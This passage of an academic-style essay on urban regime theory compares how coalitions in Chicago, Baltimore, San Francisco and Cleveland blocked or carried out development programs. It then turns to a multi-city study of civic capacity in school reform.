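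Washington died in November 1987. Jacobson (1988), in *The Washington Legacy*, found that none of the city's factions was prepared for the succession. Some of the industrial program outlived him, including planned manufacturing districts, where zoning stopped developers from turning factories into apartments or shops. Chicago created the first one in 1988. Richard M. Daley, who became mayor in 1989, initially opposed the idea, but manufacturers and neighborhood groups organized in its favor. He later gave its chief advocate, Donna Ducharme, a senior planning job, and by 2005 the city had thirteen districts.

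After Ducharme left in the mid-1990s, city hall paid more attention to expensive housing and the downtown. It increasingly financed public works with the extra property taxes expected from new development, which favored projects likely to raise property values. Only 15 of more than 110 such projects were industrial. The city kept creating manufacturing districts after much of the coalition behind them had gone, but it did less to help the firms in them. This fits Stone's rule fairly well, although manufacturing was declining across the country and might have shrunk in Chicago under any coalition.

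### The power of the market

Baltimore's hotels and Chicago's steel companies could decline to take part. The British political scientist Jonathan Davies argued in 2002 that regime theory has no adequate account of the market power behind such refusals. Stone takes private control of investment as given. But if the need for profit limits what business will accept from any coalition, programs for poor residents may keep failing even with better organizing. Davies concluded that Stone's theory did not support Stone's own hopes for more egalitarian regimes.

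Baltimore gives Davies some support. BUILD won when it asked the city to change its own contracts, and mostly lost when it tried to influence what private firms did with their money. Kathleen O'Toole, a BUILD organizer, said any campaign aimed at "the way capital is allocated" would provoke a big corporate reaction.

But these employers had benefited from public subsidies, and existing hotels could not relocate. Schmoke could have refused new subsidies to businesses that would not sign the compact, as BUILD demanded. The hotel that wanted a loan guarantee agreed to BUILD's wage, which suggests that the city had some bargaining power it did not use. One hotel is weak evidence, though, and Schmoke may have been right to fear that other investors would go elsewhere. Because he gave way, we cannot know how many would have left.

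The political scientist David Imbroscio thought regime theorists treated the division of labor between government and private investors as too fixed. In his view, community organizations, small local businesses or the city itself could do more of the investing, which would make city officials less dependent on large firms that can move. In *The necessity of urban regime change*, Imbroscio (1998) wrote that he believed cities could not correct their political and economic injustices without a fundamental change in their regimes, whereas Stone seemed to think they could. He began to outline an alternative economics for such regimes in *Overcoming the neglect of economics in urban regime theory* (Imbroscio 2003).

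Chicago shows both the promise and the limits of this idea. Between 1983 and 1987, the share of city purchases that went to local firms rose from 30 to 60 percent. If total purchases stayed at $450 million, local businesses received an extra $135 million a year, and the mayor did not need any large corporation's agreement. But most of this money had presumably been going to suppliers outside the city, some of them in the suburbs, so the region as a whole gained less. In Baltimore, the workers owned their employment agency, but it still placed people mainly in hotels and the convention center, so ownership did not protect them when the tourists stopped coming.

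Stone had already rejected economic determinism in 1993, when he argued that politics created market economies and can modify them. In a 2004 reply to both critics, "It's More Than the Economy After All", he treated the economic imperative as one pressure among several. Stone and Whelan later objected to theories that give the economic system a privileged causal role, and preferred to study politics as interwoven with economic and social arrangements. They also warned against choosing a simple theory that explains too little. This view fits cities like Baltimore reasonably well, since race, churches and unions all affected what people could do there. But it does not answer Davies, because economic pressure can be one of several pressures and still be the one that usually defeats programs for the poor.

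### A finding or a hope?

Stone argued that a fully developed regime of the fourth type would need far more resources and participation than a development regime, but he never claimed to have found one. Chicago is a weak test of this argument because he already knew what had happened there when he wrote. BUILD's campaign for the social compact is a better test because most of it came after he wrote. BUILD had votes, disciplined members and its own income, but it did not have employers or a committed mayor on its side, and it fell back on narrower goals much as the rule predicts. This supports Stone's account of the obstacles but does not show that anyone can overcome them.

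Money alone does not seem to be enough for a more ambitious agenda. *Former Baltimore Mayor Led a $130 Million Investment in Freddie Gray's Neighborhood* (Siegel 2015) describes a program that Schmoke and the developer James Rouse led in Sandtown-Winchester, starting in the 1990s. It focused on affordable housing but also addressed schools, crime, health and the local economy. In 2015 the neighborhood was still among the bleakest in the city. It might have been worse without the program, but a program in one neighborhood could do little about the loss of jobs across the city.

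Stone later put more weight on gradual change. In *Urban Affairs Review*'s Forum Dialogue (2018), he and his coauthors on *Urban Neighborhoods in a New Era* complained that a skeptical reviewer, Timothy Weaver, had overlooked the useful results of connecting many small gains. They cited research on Washington, DC, where government intervention in the conversion of apartments to condominiums had brought gradual but significant change. Small gains matter to the people who get them, but in 1993 Stone had argued that new opportunities must come on a large enough scale, and fast enough, to change what poor people expect from life. If he was right, scattered improvements may never produce the fourth type of regime.

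Baltimore's current plan is much larger. In December 2023 the mayor, BUILD and the Greater Baltimore Committee agreed to end the city's vacant property crisis within 15 years, starting with public investment in at least 37,500 properties (City of Baltimore, 2023). That averages 2,500 properties a year, more than three times the total of 767 houses listed in BUILD's history, though not every vacant property will become a new house. In July, BUILD (2023) had reported that the partners would seek at least $7.5 billion, while BUILD's *historic housing agreement signed* (2023) describes a $3 billion investment in the city's neighborhoods. The mayor and the state's housing secretary joined about 575 BUILD leaders at a meeting in October 2024, so the partnership had lasted at least until then.

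The agreement gives BUILD a much stronger place in the governing coalition than it had in the 1990s, and it promises development without displacement. But rebuilding vacant property also offers the selective incentives that made redevelopment easy to organize in New Haven. For now the fourth type remains mostly a hope. The evidence for it would be stronger if the same partners also paid for training and opened decent jobs to people living near those properties, and kept doing so after the rebuilding ended.

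## San Francisco and Cleveland: opponents of development who won disputes and then had to govern

BUILD pressed Baltimore's mayors for years but never had a mayor of its own. Critics of downtown development in Cleveland and San Francisco did. Clevelanders elected Dennis Kucinich in 1977 after he promised not to sell the city-owned electric company. San Franciscans voted for a strict limit on office building in 1986, and a year later they elected Art Agnos, whom many of the limit's backers supported. Both mayors lost their bids for reelection.

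It helps to separate three abilities in such cases. Blocking means stopping what others propose. Completing means carrying a program through until people can use what it produces. Setting the agenda means deciding which proposals a city takes seriously, including by keeping some from coming up at all.

### Six attempts to limit high-rises

San Francisco residents were good at blocking projects before they had an organized movement. In 1959 merchants and well-off neighborhoods stopped a freeway along the bay, according to Domhoff's *Why San Francisco Is (or Used to Be) Different*. Citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures, and in 1971 opponents of skyscrapers used this power to propose a height limit for new buildings. The proposal got 37 percent of the vote, and a looser limit got 43 percent the next year.

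The activists then tried to elect a friendlier government. In 1975 they helped elect Mayor George Moscone, who had promised a planning commission that would stop routinely approving high-rises. But the commission approved 8.2 million square feet of offices from 1975 to 1979, almost as much as in the previous five years. Dianne Feinstein, whom the activists considered an ally of the developers, became mayor after Moscone's assassination in November 1978. The activists formed a group called San Franciscans for Reasonable Growth and returned to ballot measures.

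Brad Paul, one of the group's founders, tells its story in SPUR's *Proposition M and the Downtown Growth Battle* (1999). SPUR is a planning organization that began as a business leaders' association in favor of urban renewal. Much of the dispute he describes was over whether office towers paid for themselves. Consultants working for the city concluded in 1979 that downtown might cost as much as 25 percent more than it brought in. The Chamber of Commerce then paid $100,000 for its own study, which found that the high-rise district produced 50 to 60 percent more revenue than it cost.

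The chamber's study counted only the cost of services inside the district's borders, so it left out schools, since the district had none. David Jones, a member of the activists' group, added a share of the budgets for schools, parks and the public hospital, which raised the yearly cost from $36 million to $94 million. He also applied the chamber's method to the four-unit building he owned and found that its revenue exceeded its costs by 10,000 percent. Jones had a good point about the method, but his own figures are debatable too, because an office worker who commutes from another city doesn't send children to San Francisco's schools, although one who moves to San Francisco might.

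The group lost in 1979, and again in 1983 by only 1,933 votes, but its campaigns still changed city policy. In 1981 the city began charging office developers a fee for housing, partly because the activists were threatening to put one on the ballot. In 1985 the supervisors, San Francisco's equivalent of a city council, adopted a Downtown Plan that lowered permitted heights and protected 266 landmark buildings. To win the 6–5 vote, Mayor Feinstein accepted a temporary limit of 950,000 square feet of new offices a year. The limit exempted millions of square feet that developers had already proposed.

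Proposition M made the limit permanent in November 1986. According to SPUR's *The Making of a Downtown Plan* (1999), the measure also halved the limit to 475,000 square feet a year until 1999, to make up for earlier approvals. It required planners to give priority to protecting housing, small businesses and the character of neighborhoods. The measure passed on the sixth attempt with 51.4 percent support, by 102,295 votes to 96,903, according to the San Francisco Department of Elections.

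Proposition M limited new office construction to about a tenth of the recent yearly average. The Los Angeles Times' *Downtown S.F. Joins Slow-Growth Ranks* reported that builders had added 25 million square feet of offices between 1979 and 1984. The activists assumed 268 square feet per office worker, so the limit would leave room for about 1,770 more workers a year.

Developers outspent the activists 4 to 1 but had less help than usual. The city already had too many empty offices, so owners of finished buildings had little reason to oppose a limit on new competitors. The Chamber of Commerce stayed out of the campaign. Such a limit might well have lost in a year when landlords and developers wanted the same thing.

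### Art Agnos and the antiregime

Art Agnos, a liberal state legislator, won the mayoralty in December 1987. Paul, a founder of the slow-growth movement, became his deputy mayor for housing and now had to get housing built.

Voters repeatedly blocked development. In 1989 they rejected a downtown baseball stadium by 2,054 votes. In November 1990 they passed an initiative against waterfront hotels by 1,768 votes. On the same day they refused, by 593 votes out of about 200,000, to exempt Mission Bay from the office limit. Mission Bay was a huge development that the real estate company Catellus wanted to build on old railroad yards. Agnos had supported both the stadium and the exemption, so he was losing to many of the people who had helped elect him.

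The 1990 ballot also included a proposal to spend $15 million a year on affordable housing, which was close to what the movement's housing advocates wanted. Voters rejected it, with 54 percent opposed. The result suggests that many people who would vote against an office development would not vote to pay for homes, though the totals can't show how any individual voted.

In *Left Coast City*, a 1992 book about San Francisco's progressive movement, the political scientist Richard DeLeon called the city's new political order an antiregime, a coalition that can block projects but cannot carry out a program of its own. He described it as "set up defensively" to prevent the old pro-growth regime from returning, and said such an order "cannot last". To govern, the progressives would have to settle their own disagreements and find a way to work with private investors. He doubted that small businesses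 alone could support everything they wanted.

An antiregime is easier to assemble than a regime because its members need to agree only on what they oppose. In the Mission Bay vote, slow-growth activists fought the exemption because they wanted fewer offices, while downtown landlords fought it because they had empty offices to rent. Together they could defeat it, but they could hardly have agreed on what to build there instead.

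Agnos did preside over one big physical change. In 1991 the city began tearing down the Embarcadero Freeway, which voters had refused by more than two to one to remove in 1986. But the project only removed a road, which an earthquake had already damaged and closed in 1989.

Frank Jordan, a former police chief who was friendlier to development, defeated Agnos in 1991. That November, 67 percent of voters also approved a ban on deputy mayors, the post Paul had held. These results fit DeLeon's account of a movement that could not govern, but they are weak evidence for it because the economy was in recession and people had many reasons unrelated to his coalition to dislike an incumbent.

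### The projects come back

Domhoff thinks DeLeon was wrong to conclude that the growth coalition had fallen apart. He argues that Mission Bay stalled because the office market was weak and because landlords and developers disagreed. Once the economy recovered, most of what voters had blocked went ahead.

The office limit restricted developers less than it seemed it would. They rarely wanted to build during the slump of the early 1990s, and unused allowances carried over from year to year. Several million square feet had accumulated by the end of the slump (SPUR, 2020). During the internet boom of the late 1990s, developers also avoided the limit by describing offices as space for "business services" or research, uses the limit did not cover.

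In 2000 the activists tried to close these loopholes with Proposition L. Mayor Willie Brown, a former lawyer for Catellus, supported the weaker Proposition K. SPUR's *Propositions K and L* (2000) described the main question as whether to allow more jobs downtown. Voters rejected K by a wide margin and L by 1,272 votes, so the loopholes stayed open.

The same voters gave progressives a large majority on the board of supervisors. In *Some Thoughts on District Elections and the New Progressive Majority*, DeLeon (2001) was still unsure whether they could govern, and he warned that voters might turn against district elections if they got only gridlock. Almost twenty years later, in San Francisco State University's *Professor DeLeon Discusses San Francisco's Moderate/Progressive Divide* (2020), he said that this board had taken more control of the planning bureaucracy. This was a real gain, but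 it mainly put the board in a stronger position to review what others wanted to build.

Opposition changed some of the projects. Voters approved a baseball stadium by two to one in 1996, after the team's new owners agreed to pay for most of it. Catellus's final plan for Mission Bay had 6,000 homes, including 1,700 at subsidized prices, and a new campus for the University of California's medical school. Calvin Welch, who negotiated for the housing activists, called it "a hell of a deal". But the city's 1987 plan had contained slightly more affordable housing, so the long delay kept affordable housing in the plan without increasing it.

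Proposition M even made some of the movement's goals harder to reach. It strengthened discretionary review, a procedure that lets people living near a proposed building demand a special hearing. Middle-class residents could use it against affordable housing as easily as against offices. When planners proposed low-income homes on Potrero Hill in 1990, neighbors' objections included a claim that an endangered spider lived on the site. Mission Bay appealed to the housing activists partly because almost nobody lived close enough to object.

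### Cleveland keeps its power company

Kucinich was 31 when he became mayor of Cleveland, which had lost about a third of its population. The city owned a small electricity company, usually called Muny Light, which competed with the much larger Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company. In January 1979 The Harvard Crimson described Muny Light as 64 years old, full of maintenance problems and dependent on purchased power. But Kucinich refused to sell it because he thought its competition kept the private company's rates down, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Mayoral Administration of Dennis J. Kucinich*.

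Cleveland had been using bond money to pay its operating costs before Kucinich took office, and he continued the practice. In July 1978 nobody could account for $50 million in bonds, so the rating agencies lowered the city's credit rating. The next month Kucinich barely survived a recall election that his opponents had organized after he publicly fired the police chief.

Cities often repay short-term notes by issuing new ones, which works as long as lenders are willing. On December 15, 1978, Cleveland had $15.5 million in notes due, of which six local banks held $14 million. The banks refused to renew them. Cleveland Trust, one of the six, rejected the mayor's plan to guarantee repayment because it considered the plan a stopgap, and the city council turned down his last proposal that day. Cleveland became the first major American city to default since the Depression. The notes due came to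 only about $26 per resident, but the city could not raise the money without its usual lenders.

Many people in Cleveland believed that the banks were trying to force the city to sell Muny Light. Ideastream's *30 Years Since Cleveland Defaulted* (2008) reports that some local banks partly owned the private electricity company. It also reports that people and businesses were leaving the city, while the council kept increasing spending but refused to raise taxes. These explanations are compatible, because the city's finances gave banks good reason not to lend in 1978 and also gave any banker who wanted Muny Light sold a good opportunity to apply pressure.

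The Daily Collegian (1978) reported that Kucinich planned to lay off 3,500 city employees, or 35 percent of the workforce, and would not let a state board control the city's finances. In a special election in February 1979, voters decided to keep Muny Light and raised the city income tax by half a percentage point. But in November they replaced Kucinich with George Voinovich, a Republican.

Todd Swanstrom, who had worked for both Kucinich and Voinovich, used these events in *The Crisis of Growth Politics* (1985) to show how private investment affects city politics. Cleveland had been giving tax breaks to downtown developers while its working-class neighborhoods declined. Kucinich attacked this policy, and the default ended a tax break program that Swanstrom considered ineffective. But Swanstrom found that Kucinich never managed to put forward a positive program of his own.

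The journalist John Judis, in *Decline and Fall*, thought the banks were only part of the problem. Kucinich had directed people's anger at the banks during the Muny Light campaign, but he had not overcome the divisions between Black and white voters. Paul Ryder, an Ohio activist Judis quotes, said voters would put up with hardship only if they saw better services or a growing organization; Kucinich had little of either to offer.

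Voinovich asked two large local foundations for help the day after his election, according to the Cleveland Foundation's *Digging Out from Default*. New loans paid off the old notes in November 1980, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Cleveland licks its default but faces borrowing battle* (1980) reported that the city still could not sell bonds. Comparing Voinovich with Kucinich favors regime theory, since Voinovich had much the same city and debts but better relations with lenders and business. He also had the income from a tax increase that voters had approved under Kucinich.

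The case for keeping Muny Light looked better as time passed. The city still owned it thirty years later, under the name Cleveland Public Power, so the private company had never gained a monopoly. In 1998 the city council honored Kucinich for refusing to sell. By then he had returned to politics, and a consultant quoted by Cleveland Magazine compared Muny Light to a boxer's championship belt. His popularity doesn't show that the city gained financially, which would depend on how much customers of both companies saved and how much the city spent on repairs and lost through the default. But if Kucinich was right about rates, selling Muny Light to satisfy the banks for a year or two would have been a serious loss, because residents could not easily have bought it back.

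### Kalamazoo and a scorecard

Kalamazoo's small property owners had a simpler task than Kucinich because they needed nothing from banks or builders once their referendum had stopped redevelopment. A finished project might not have helped them much. Planners completed one part of an ambitious downtown design, a pedestrian mall that was the first of its kind in the country. But they also turned nearby streets into fast one-way roads that made the mall hard to reach, and its shops gradually closed, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Farmers Market District*.

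| Group | Blocking | Completing | Setting the agenda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco's slow-growth movement, 1986 to 1991 | High: limited offices and defeated a stadium | Low: won fees for housing, but lost the vote for a housing fund | High: made developers' effects on housing and transit a standard subject |
| Kucinich's administration in Cleveland, 1977 to 1979 | High on the sale of Muny Light | Low: default, planned layoffs and no lasting program | Medium: made public power a central issue, but debts dictated much of the rest |
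| Kalamazoo's small property owners | High: ended the redevelopment program | Untested: they had nothing to build | Low: removed one program without offering another |

These scores are rough, and the one for San Francisco's agenda setting is the most debatable. Developers came to expect to have to offer housing money or open space, which was a big change from the 1960s. But they still decided when to propose a project and what kind it would be, so the opponents of development influenced the agenda without controlling it.

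### When a veto is enough

Regime theorists usually treat governing as producing something new, which seems too narrow when people want to keep what they have. The San Franciscans who stopped the freeway in 1959 wanted a waterfront without one. They got it, and that outcome required no funding or staff.

How much a veto achieves depends on what is required to keep the protected thing going. A street stays sunny as long as nobody builds a tower beside it. Muny Light needed repairs, managers and a supply of electricity, so refusing to sell it would have achieved little if later governments had let it fail. Neighborhoods are somewhere in between. San Francisco's height limits protected houses quite well, but they could not keep residents in those houses when rents rose steeply in the late 1990s, and tenants had to win separate protections to stay.

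Groups that rely on vetoes may also have to keep winning. Catellus first brought a plan for Mission Bay to the city in 1981 and returned with different plans until it succeeded. Each time, its opponents needed members, money and legal skill. A group that can hold these together for decades has some governing capacity, even if it never builds anything. On this view, San Francisco's neighborhood groups governed rather well when they wanted to keep their streets as they were. The housing activists had a much harder aim because they wanted apartments built, which they could not achieve with a veto.

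### McGovern's two stages

A sharp contrast between blocking and governing may also obscure how groups become able to govern. McGovern argues that regime theorists pay too little attention to what happens before officials and business leaders form a governing coalition. In his 2019 framework, the first stage is mobilization, in which groups gather resources, build organizations and come to see their problems as political. They may then form a coalition to win an election. In the governance stage, the winners try to turn that coalition into one that can carry out a program.

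His main example is Philadelphia, where Jim Kenney won the mayoralty in 2015 with support from building unions, immigrants, LGBTQ groups and critics of harsh policing. As regime theory would predict, Kenney quickly sought good relations with business, but he also proposed a tax on sugary drinks to pay for preschool, parks and schools that offered social services. Housing advocates wanted a fee on development, which business and the building unions opposed and Kenney did not support. The advocates got the city council to pass one anyway, and Kenney then agreed to a large increase in money for affordable housing.

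Stone would attribute Kucinich's failure mainly to his relations with the banks. McGovern's framework gives more weight to an earlier problem, which was that Kucinich had won office without building organizations that could support him between elections or bring Black and white residents together. We can't determine from Cleveland which mattered more, because Kucinich lacked both lenders and a strong organization. San Francisco is a more useful case because its activists had been organizing for sixteen years when Agnos took office, and they still could not pass a housing fund. Mobilization had given them skilled leaders and a reliable way to stop projects, but not a majority for spending money.

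McGovern's approach works better for an older dispute in the same city. In the late 1960s San Francisco's Redevelopment Agency was clearing Yerba Buena, a district of cheap hotels near downtown, to make room for a convention center and offices. Retired union members who lived there organized the other tenants and found lawyers. In 1970 they persuaded a federal judge to halt the project because the agency had no adequate plan for rehousing the tenants. According to Domhoff, after three years of delay the agency gave the tenants' development corporation the right to build 400 affordable homes. The corporation finished its first building, with 112 apartments, in 1979 and opened another with 70 in 1982.

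These tenants went from blocking a project to completing one. The injunction gave them leverage that downtown bankers usually have, because the agency could not proceed without their agreement. They used it to get land and a contract, but they could not have paid for the apartments without federal money, and the federal government was cutting its support for housing by the time Agnos became mayor.

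## Eleven cities and their schools: measuring civic capacity

The tenants of Yerba Buena needed help from only a few organizations to build their apartments, but school reform takes thousands of people, usually for years. It also lacks the contracts and fees that helped hold New Haven's redevelopment together. Stone, Doherty and colleagues write in *Schools and Disadvantaged Neighborhoods* that teachers may have to give up more of their time, unions may have to reopen their contracts, and companies may have to recruit young people in ways they have never tried.

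They compare the problem to an assurance game, an idea they take from the political scientist Dennis Chong. People in such a game will contribute to a common purpose only if enough others do too. Suppose a school system, a hospital and an employers' association are considering a training program. Each would put in $100,000 and get back $300,000, but the program works only if all three contribute. An organization that thinks each of the others is 50 percent likely to contribute, independently of the other, puts the chance of success at 25 percent. Its expected return on $100,000 is only $75,000, so it keeps its money, although all three want the program. With five partners instead of two, it would contribute only if it thought each of them was more than 80 percent likely to do so.

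Civic capacity is the ability of a city's sectors to act together on a shared problem. In the 1990s, Stone, Jeffrey Henig, Bryan Jones and others studied why some cities seemed to have more of it than others when they tried to improve their schools.

### Asking 516 people about their schools

The study became known as the Civic Capacity and Urban Education Project. A grant abstract reproduced by Grantome shows that the original plan listed ten cities. The researchers later dropped Miami and Philadelphia and added Boston, Pittsburgh and St. Louis to the remaining eight: Atlanta, Baltimore, Denver, Detroit, Houston, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington.

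Teams worked in the eleven cities through much of 1993 and 1994. Henig explains in *Building Conditions for Sustainable School Reform in the District of Columbia* (1999) that all the teams used the same field guide. They collected documents and asked people how they understood the schools' problems, who cooperated with whom, and which reforms were under way.

Marschall and Shah (2005), in *Keeping Policy Churn Off the Agenda*, count 516 interviews, from 26 in Houston to 63 in Detroit. Some interviewees were "general influentials", people who mattered in many kinds of local decisions. Others were active in community organizations such as churches, parents' associations and neighborhood groups, and the rest were specialists who knew how the schools carried out their policies. The teams also asked interviewees to name up to five important participants in local education. This resembles the reputational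 method Floyd Hunter used to find out who was powerful, but these researchers also wanted to know whether people from different parts of the city gave similar answers.

Stone, Henig, Jones and Carol Pierannunzi reported the main results in *Building civic capacity* (2001). They looked for a shared understanding of the problem and for civic mobilization, meaning that different sectors had come together to act on it. *A Philadelphia Story* (Gold, Simon and colleagues, 2007) summarizes the main finding, which is that cities with high civic capacity were far more successful at designing, carrying out and sustaining reforms.

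Another of the project's books compared Pittsburgh, Boston and St. Louis from the late 1980s to 1997. John Portz and Lana Stein, two of its authors, returned to the three cities with Sabina Deitrick in the Annenberg Institute for School Reform's *Communities and Schools* (2009). They report that Pittsburgh came first in the original comparison, Boston second and St. Louis a weak third.

### From answers to a ranking

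Marschall and Shah used the project's interviews to rank all eleven cities differently. They focused on the four groups that interviewees most often named as important: school administrators, business, local government and community groups. For each group, they calculated the percentage of members who named their own group, then averaged the four percentages. If 90 percent of a city's administrators named administrators, 60 percent of its businesspeople named business, and the other two groups scored 80 and 70 percent, the city scored 75 percent.

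They calculated similar averages for agreement on the schools' main problem and on the best solution, and also measured the share of people who named the mayor as a key figure. A city's overall position depends on its average rank on these four measures.

| City, in order of overall rank | People counted | Named their own group | Agreed on the problem | Agreed on the solution | Named the mayor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
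| Baltimore | 23 | 81% | 83% | 66% | 68% |
| Detroit | 24 | 83% | 80% | 61% | 45% |
| Boston | 21 | 77% | 83% | 40% | 78% |
| Pittsburgh | 24 | 62% | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Atlanta | 22 | 70% | 74% | 63% | 32% |
| San Francisco (tied) | 22 | 76% | 50% | 69% | 36% |
| Denver (tied) | 25 | 80% | 75% | 49% | 45% |
| Washington | 29 | 64% | 73% | 56% | 65% |
| Los Angeles | 27 | 80% | 57% | 59% | 32% |
| St. Louis | 30 | 58% | 64% | 61% | 47% |
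| Houston | 12 | 52% | 40% | 62% | 23% |

St. Louis does badly here too, but Pittsburgh falls behind Boston. The cities' ranking evidently depends on what the researchers count. Businesspeople may consider business important to the schools without having done anything for them, so a city can score well on the first measure without much joint action.

The numbers of respondents are also very small. Houston's last place is based on the answers of twelve people. If three of them came from each group, one person's answer could change the city's score by about eight percentage points, so differences between cities in the middle of the table are hardly worth interpreting.

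The four measures also probably do not describe a single ability. Cities where people agreed more about solutions tended to score lower on the other three measures, though with only eleven cities this could be chance. The one statistically significant correlation, 0.74, was between naming the mayor and agreeing on the problem. Marschall and Shah think strong mayors may help people reach agreement. But another table in their article gives different mayoral figures for five cities, and with those figures the correlation falls to about 0.60, just short of the usual standard for significance.

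Marschall and Shah also checked the interviews against each city's leading newspaper for 1993 and 1994. In six cities, the main problem in the newspaper's coverage matched the one interviewees named most often, and in four the main solution matched. Both matched only in Boston, San Francisco and Washington, and neither matched in Baltimore or Detroit, the two cities at the top of the ranking.

The newspapers were more informative about who supported the most popular reform. Articles mentioned supporters 66 times and opponents 4 times in Pittsburgh, and 58 and 10 times in Boston. In Baltimore, they mentioned opponents more often than supporters, 6 times to 3. These counts fit the project's favorable assessment of Pittsburgh and Boston, but fit Baltimore's first place in the later ranking less well.

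### Pittsburgh and St. Louis

Business leaders in both Pittsburgh and St. Louis had an organization for civic projects. Pittsburgh's Allegheny Conference on Community Development had a permanent staff that worked on many kinds of local problems. Civic Progress, which represented the largest companies in St. Louis, had hardly any staff and borrowed people from its members when it took up an issue. Stone and colleagues describe the Pittsburgh group as fairly productive and the impact of Civic Progress as very limited.

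From the early 1980s, Pittsburgh's superintendent, Richard Wallace, built close relationships with the Allegheny Conference and the University of Pittsburgh, which gave the schools a great deal of help. In St. Louis, administrators guarded what authority they had left under a court-supervised desegregation agreement and formed only narrow partnerships with outsiders. Civic Progress also preferred narrow partnerships. It helped finance some school board campaigns, and its members sometimes adopted a particular school, but it avoided broader commitments. About half the city's children attended private or parochial schools, and few if any of the white elected officials had gone to public schools or sent their children there.

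St. Louis seemed to have a chance to change in 2003. A settlement of the desegregation case had reduced the school board from twelve members to seven, and four of the seats were up for election that April. Mayor Francis Slay put together a slate of two Black and two white candidates. Civic Progress paid for most of the campaign, the teachers' union endorsed three of the four, and the slate won easily.

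The new majority then paid $5 million to hire a firm that specialized in rescuing failing companies, and made one of its executives acting superintendent. He had turned around the clothing company Brooks Brothers. The board had consulted few people before hiring the firm, and the union feared layoffs. Board members also learned that the district's deficit was $73 million, not the $20 million they had expected. They closed twelve schools, most of them on the city's predominantly Black north side, and angry crowds filled the board's meetings. Opponents of the reforms won the next two elections and dismissed the superintendent the reformers had finally found. In 2007 the state took over the district.

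The reformers had built their coalition to win four seats, without securing the cooperation of the teachers, parents and neighborhoods who would have to live with the board's decisions. Because they had money, votes and the mayor's support, an observer in April 2003 could still reasonably have expected them to govern the schools.

Pittsburgh's civic capacity was fragile too. The district had three superintendents between 1992 and 1999, and as the regional economy declined, business leaders focused more on economic development than on schools. The next superintendent, John Thompson, proposed closing eighteen schools and raising taxes, which divided people by race and class. In 2002 three local foundations publicly withdrew $3.5 million from the district because of its infighting.

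The foundations stayed involved in the schools, however, by supporting a new organization, A+ Schools, which published yearly reports on student achievement and sent forty volunteers to evaluate the school board. After Mark Roosevelt became superintendent in 2005, the district closed 22 schools in one year, more than Thompson had proposed, and this time a majority of the board supported the closures. The outside money and the organizations that connected the schools to the rest of the city probably made this recovery easier, though Roosevelt may also have been better at the job than Thompson.

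### Why agreement did not lead to joint action

Nearly everyone the project interviewed could name something wrong with the schools. In seven of the eleven cities, Marschall and Shah found more than 70 percent agreement on the main problem, but no city reached 70 percent on the solution. They connect this to what the political scientist Frederick Hess calls policy churn, in which each new set of leaders introduces its own reforms before anyone has finished the old ones.

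Disagreement about solutions explains only part of this. Across the cities, agreement averaged 68 percent on problems and 59 percent on solutions, which is not a huge difference. In San Francisco, Los Angeles and Houston, people agreed more about solutions than about problems.

Henig's team had expected some cities to be trying many reforms and others few or none, but almost every city had at least some examples of almost every type, so the difficulty was not simply that schools refused to change. Researchers in Chicago called schools that collected programs in this way "Christmas tree" schools. Henig compares reform to kicking a stone uphill, since one good kick starts the stone but isn't enough to keep it moving. He cites a national study by Lee and Smith in which students did better at schools that had adopted at least three of twelve unconventional practices, but the advantage seemed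 smaller at schools that had adopted too many.

A superintendent who wanted to make a reputation could start a program with a grant and a few enthusiastic teachers. Keeping it going required people to believe that others would stay, and policy churn gave them good reason to doubt it. Teachers who had seen four programs disappear would sensibly put little effort into the fifth, making it more likely to fail.

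Jobs made trust harder to build, because in many cities the school system was a major employer of the Black middle class. The political scientist Marion Orr uses the term employment regime for a coalition of administrators, school activists and union leaders who control school policy and use it to protect their positions. Such a coalition has plenty of selective incentives to offer, since it controls salaries, promotions and contracts, and it can govern quite effectively unless it is asked to change how the schools work.

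In St. Louis, Black politicians were allied with the Black professionals who worked for the schools, and other politicians were also mainly interested in the schools as a source of patronage jobs. This helps explain why a bank director might see a proposal to make principals more accountable as an ordinary management reform, while a Black principal might see white business leaders, whose own children went to school elsewhere, threatening one of the few large institutions where Black professionals had secure careers. Stone and colleagues warn that people may see such reforms as racially motivated unless they get concrete reassurance.

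They mention one form of reassurance, a policy called "transfer with dignity". When the principal and most teachers at a school adopted a reform, teachers who objected could move to another school in the district and keep their seniority. This protected their jobs without letting them veto the reform. But another school has to take them, and a district that is closing schools and laying off staff cannot easily offer this guarantee. Employment and race were therefore hardest to deal with in the cities that had the least money for reassurance.

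### Whether the children learned more

In 2003, the political theorist Stephen Macedo made the best-known criticism of the project, that it did not connect civic capacity to student outcomes. If high-capacity cities had more durable reforms but no better test scores or graduation rates, it would be hard to see why parents should care about civic capacity.

The project's grant abstract shows how this gap arose. The project aimed to determine which civic arrangements succeeded in "initiating and sustaining education reform". That is a reasonable question about politics, but it doesn't address whether the reforms were good, and a city can sustain a bad reform for a long time.

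Portz, Stein and Deitrick concede that civic capacity will not raise test scores by itself. They call it "an enabling factor rather than a determinative one", because a district still needs a suitable curriculum, good teaching and training for its teachers. In their view, civic capacity gives a city time to put these in place across all its schools.

Boston is their best example. Thomas Menino was mayor throughout the decade they studied, from 1997 to 2007, and Thomas Payzant was superintendent for eleven years. Mayors had appointed the school board since 1992, which ended years of budget fights between the mayor and the board. The Boston Plan for Excellence, a business-backed organization, had more than 25 staff and played a key part in raising over $65 million for the schools between 1995 and 2004. Test scores rose, and Boston won a national prize for urban school districts in 2006. But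 almost half of its tenth-graders did not reach the state's proficiency level in mathematics and English, and too many students dropped out.

In Pittsburgh, where support collapsed and recovered, test results were mixed, and in St. Louis they declined. The order of the cities is consistent with the theory of civic capacity, but there are only three of them, and they differ in other ways. In St. Louis, 82 percent of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 71 percent in Boston and 66 percent in Pittsburgh. Some of the difference in results may come from poverty or state policy.

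The defenders' reply is sensible but makes their claim harder to refute. If civic capacity only enables improvement, a high-capacity city with poor scores does not count against the claim, because something else may have gone wrong. A city that made large, lasting gains without much cooperation outside the school system would count against it. To look for one, researchers would have to measure capacity at the start, then follow the same groups of students for perhaps ten years and compare them with students from similar families elsewhere.

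### Explaining effort by effort

Explanations based on civic capacity can become circular in the same way as those based on feasibility in New Haven. A researcher who rates Boston's capacity highly because business and foundations raised so much money for school reform cannot then use that capacity to explain the reform.

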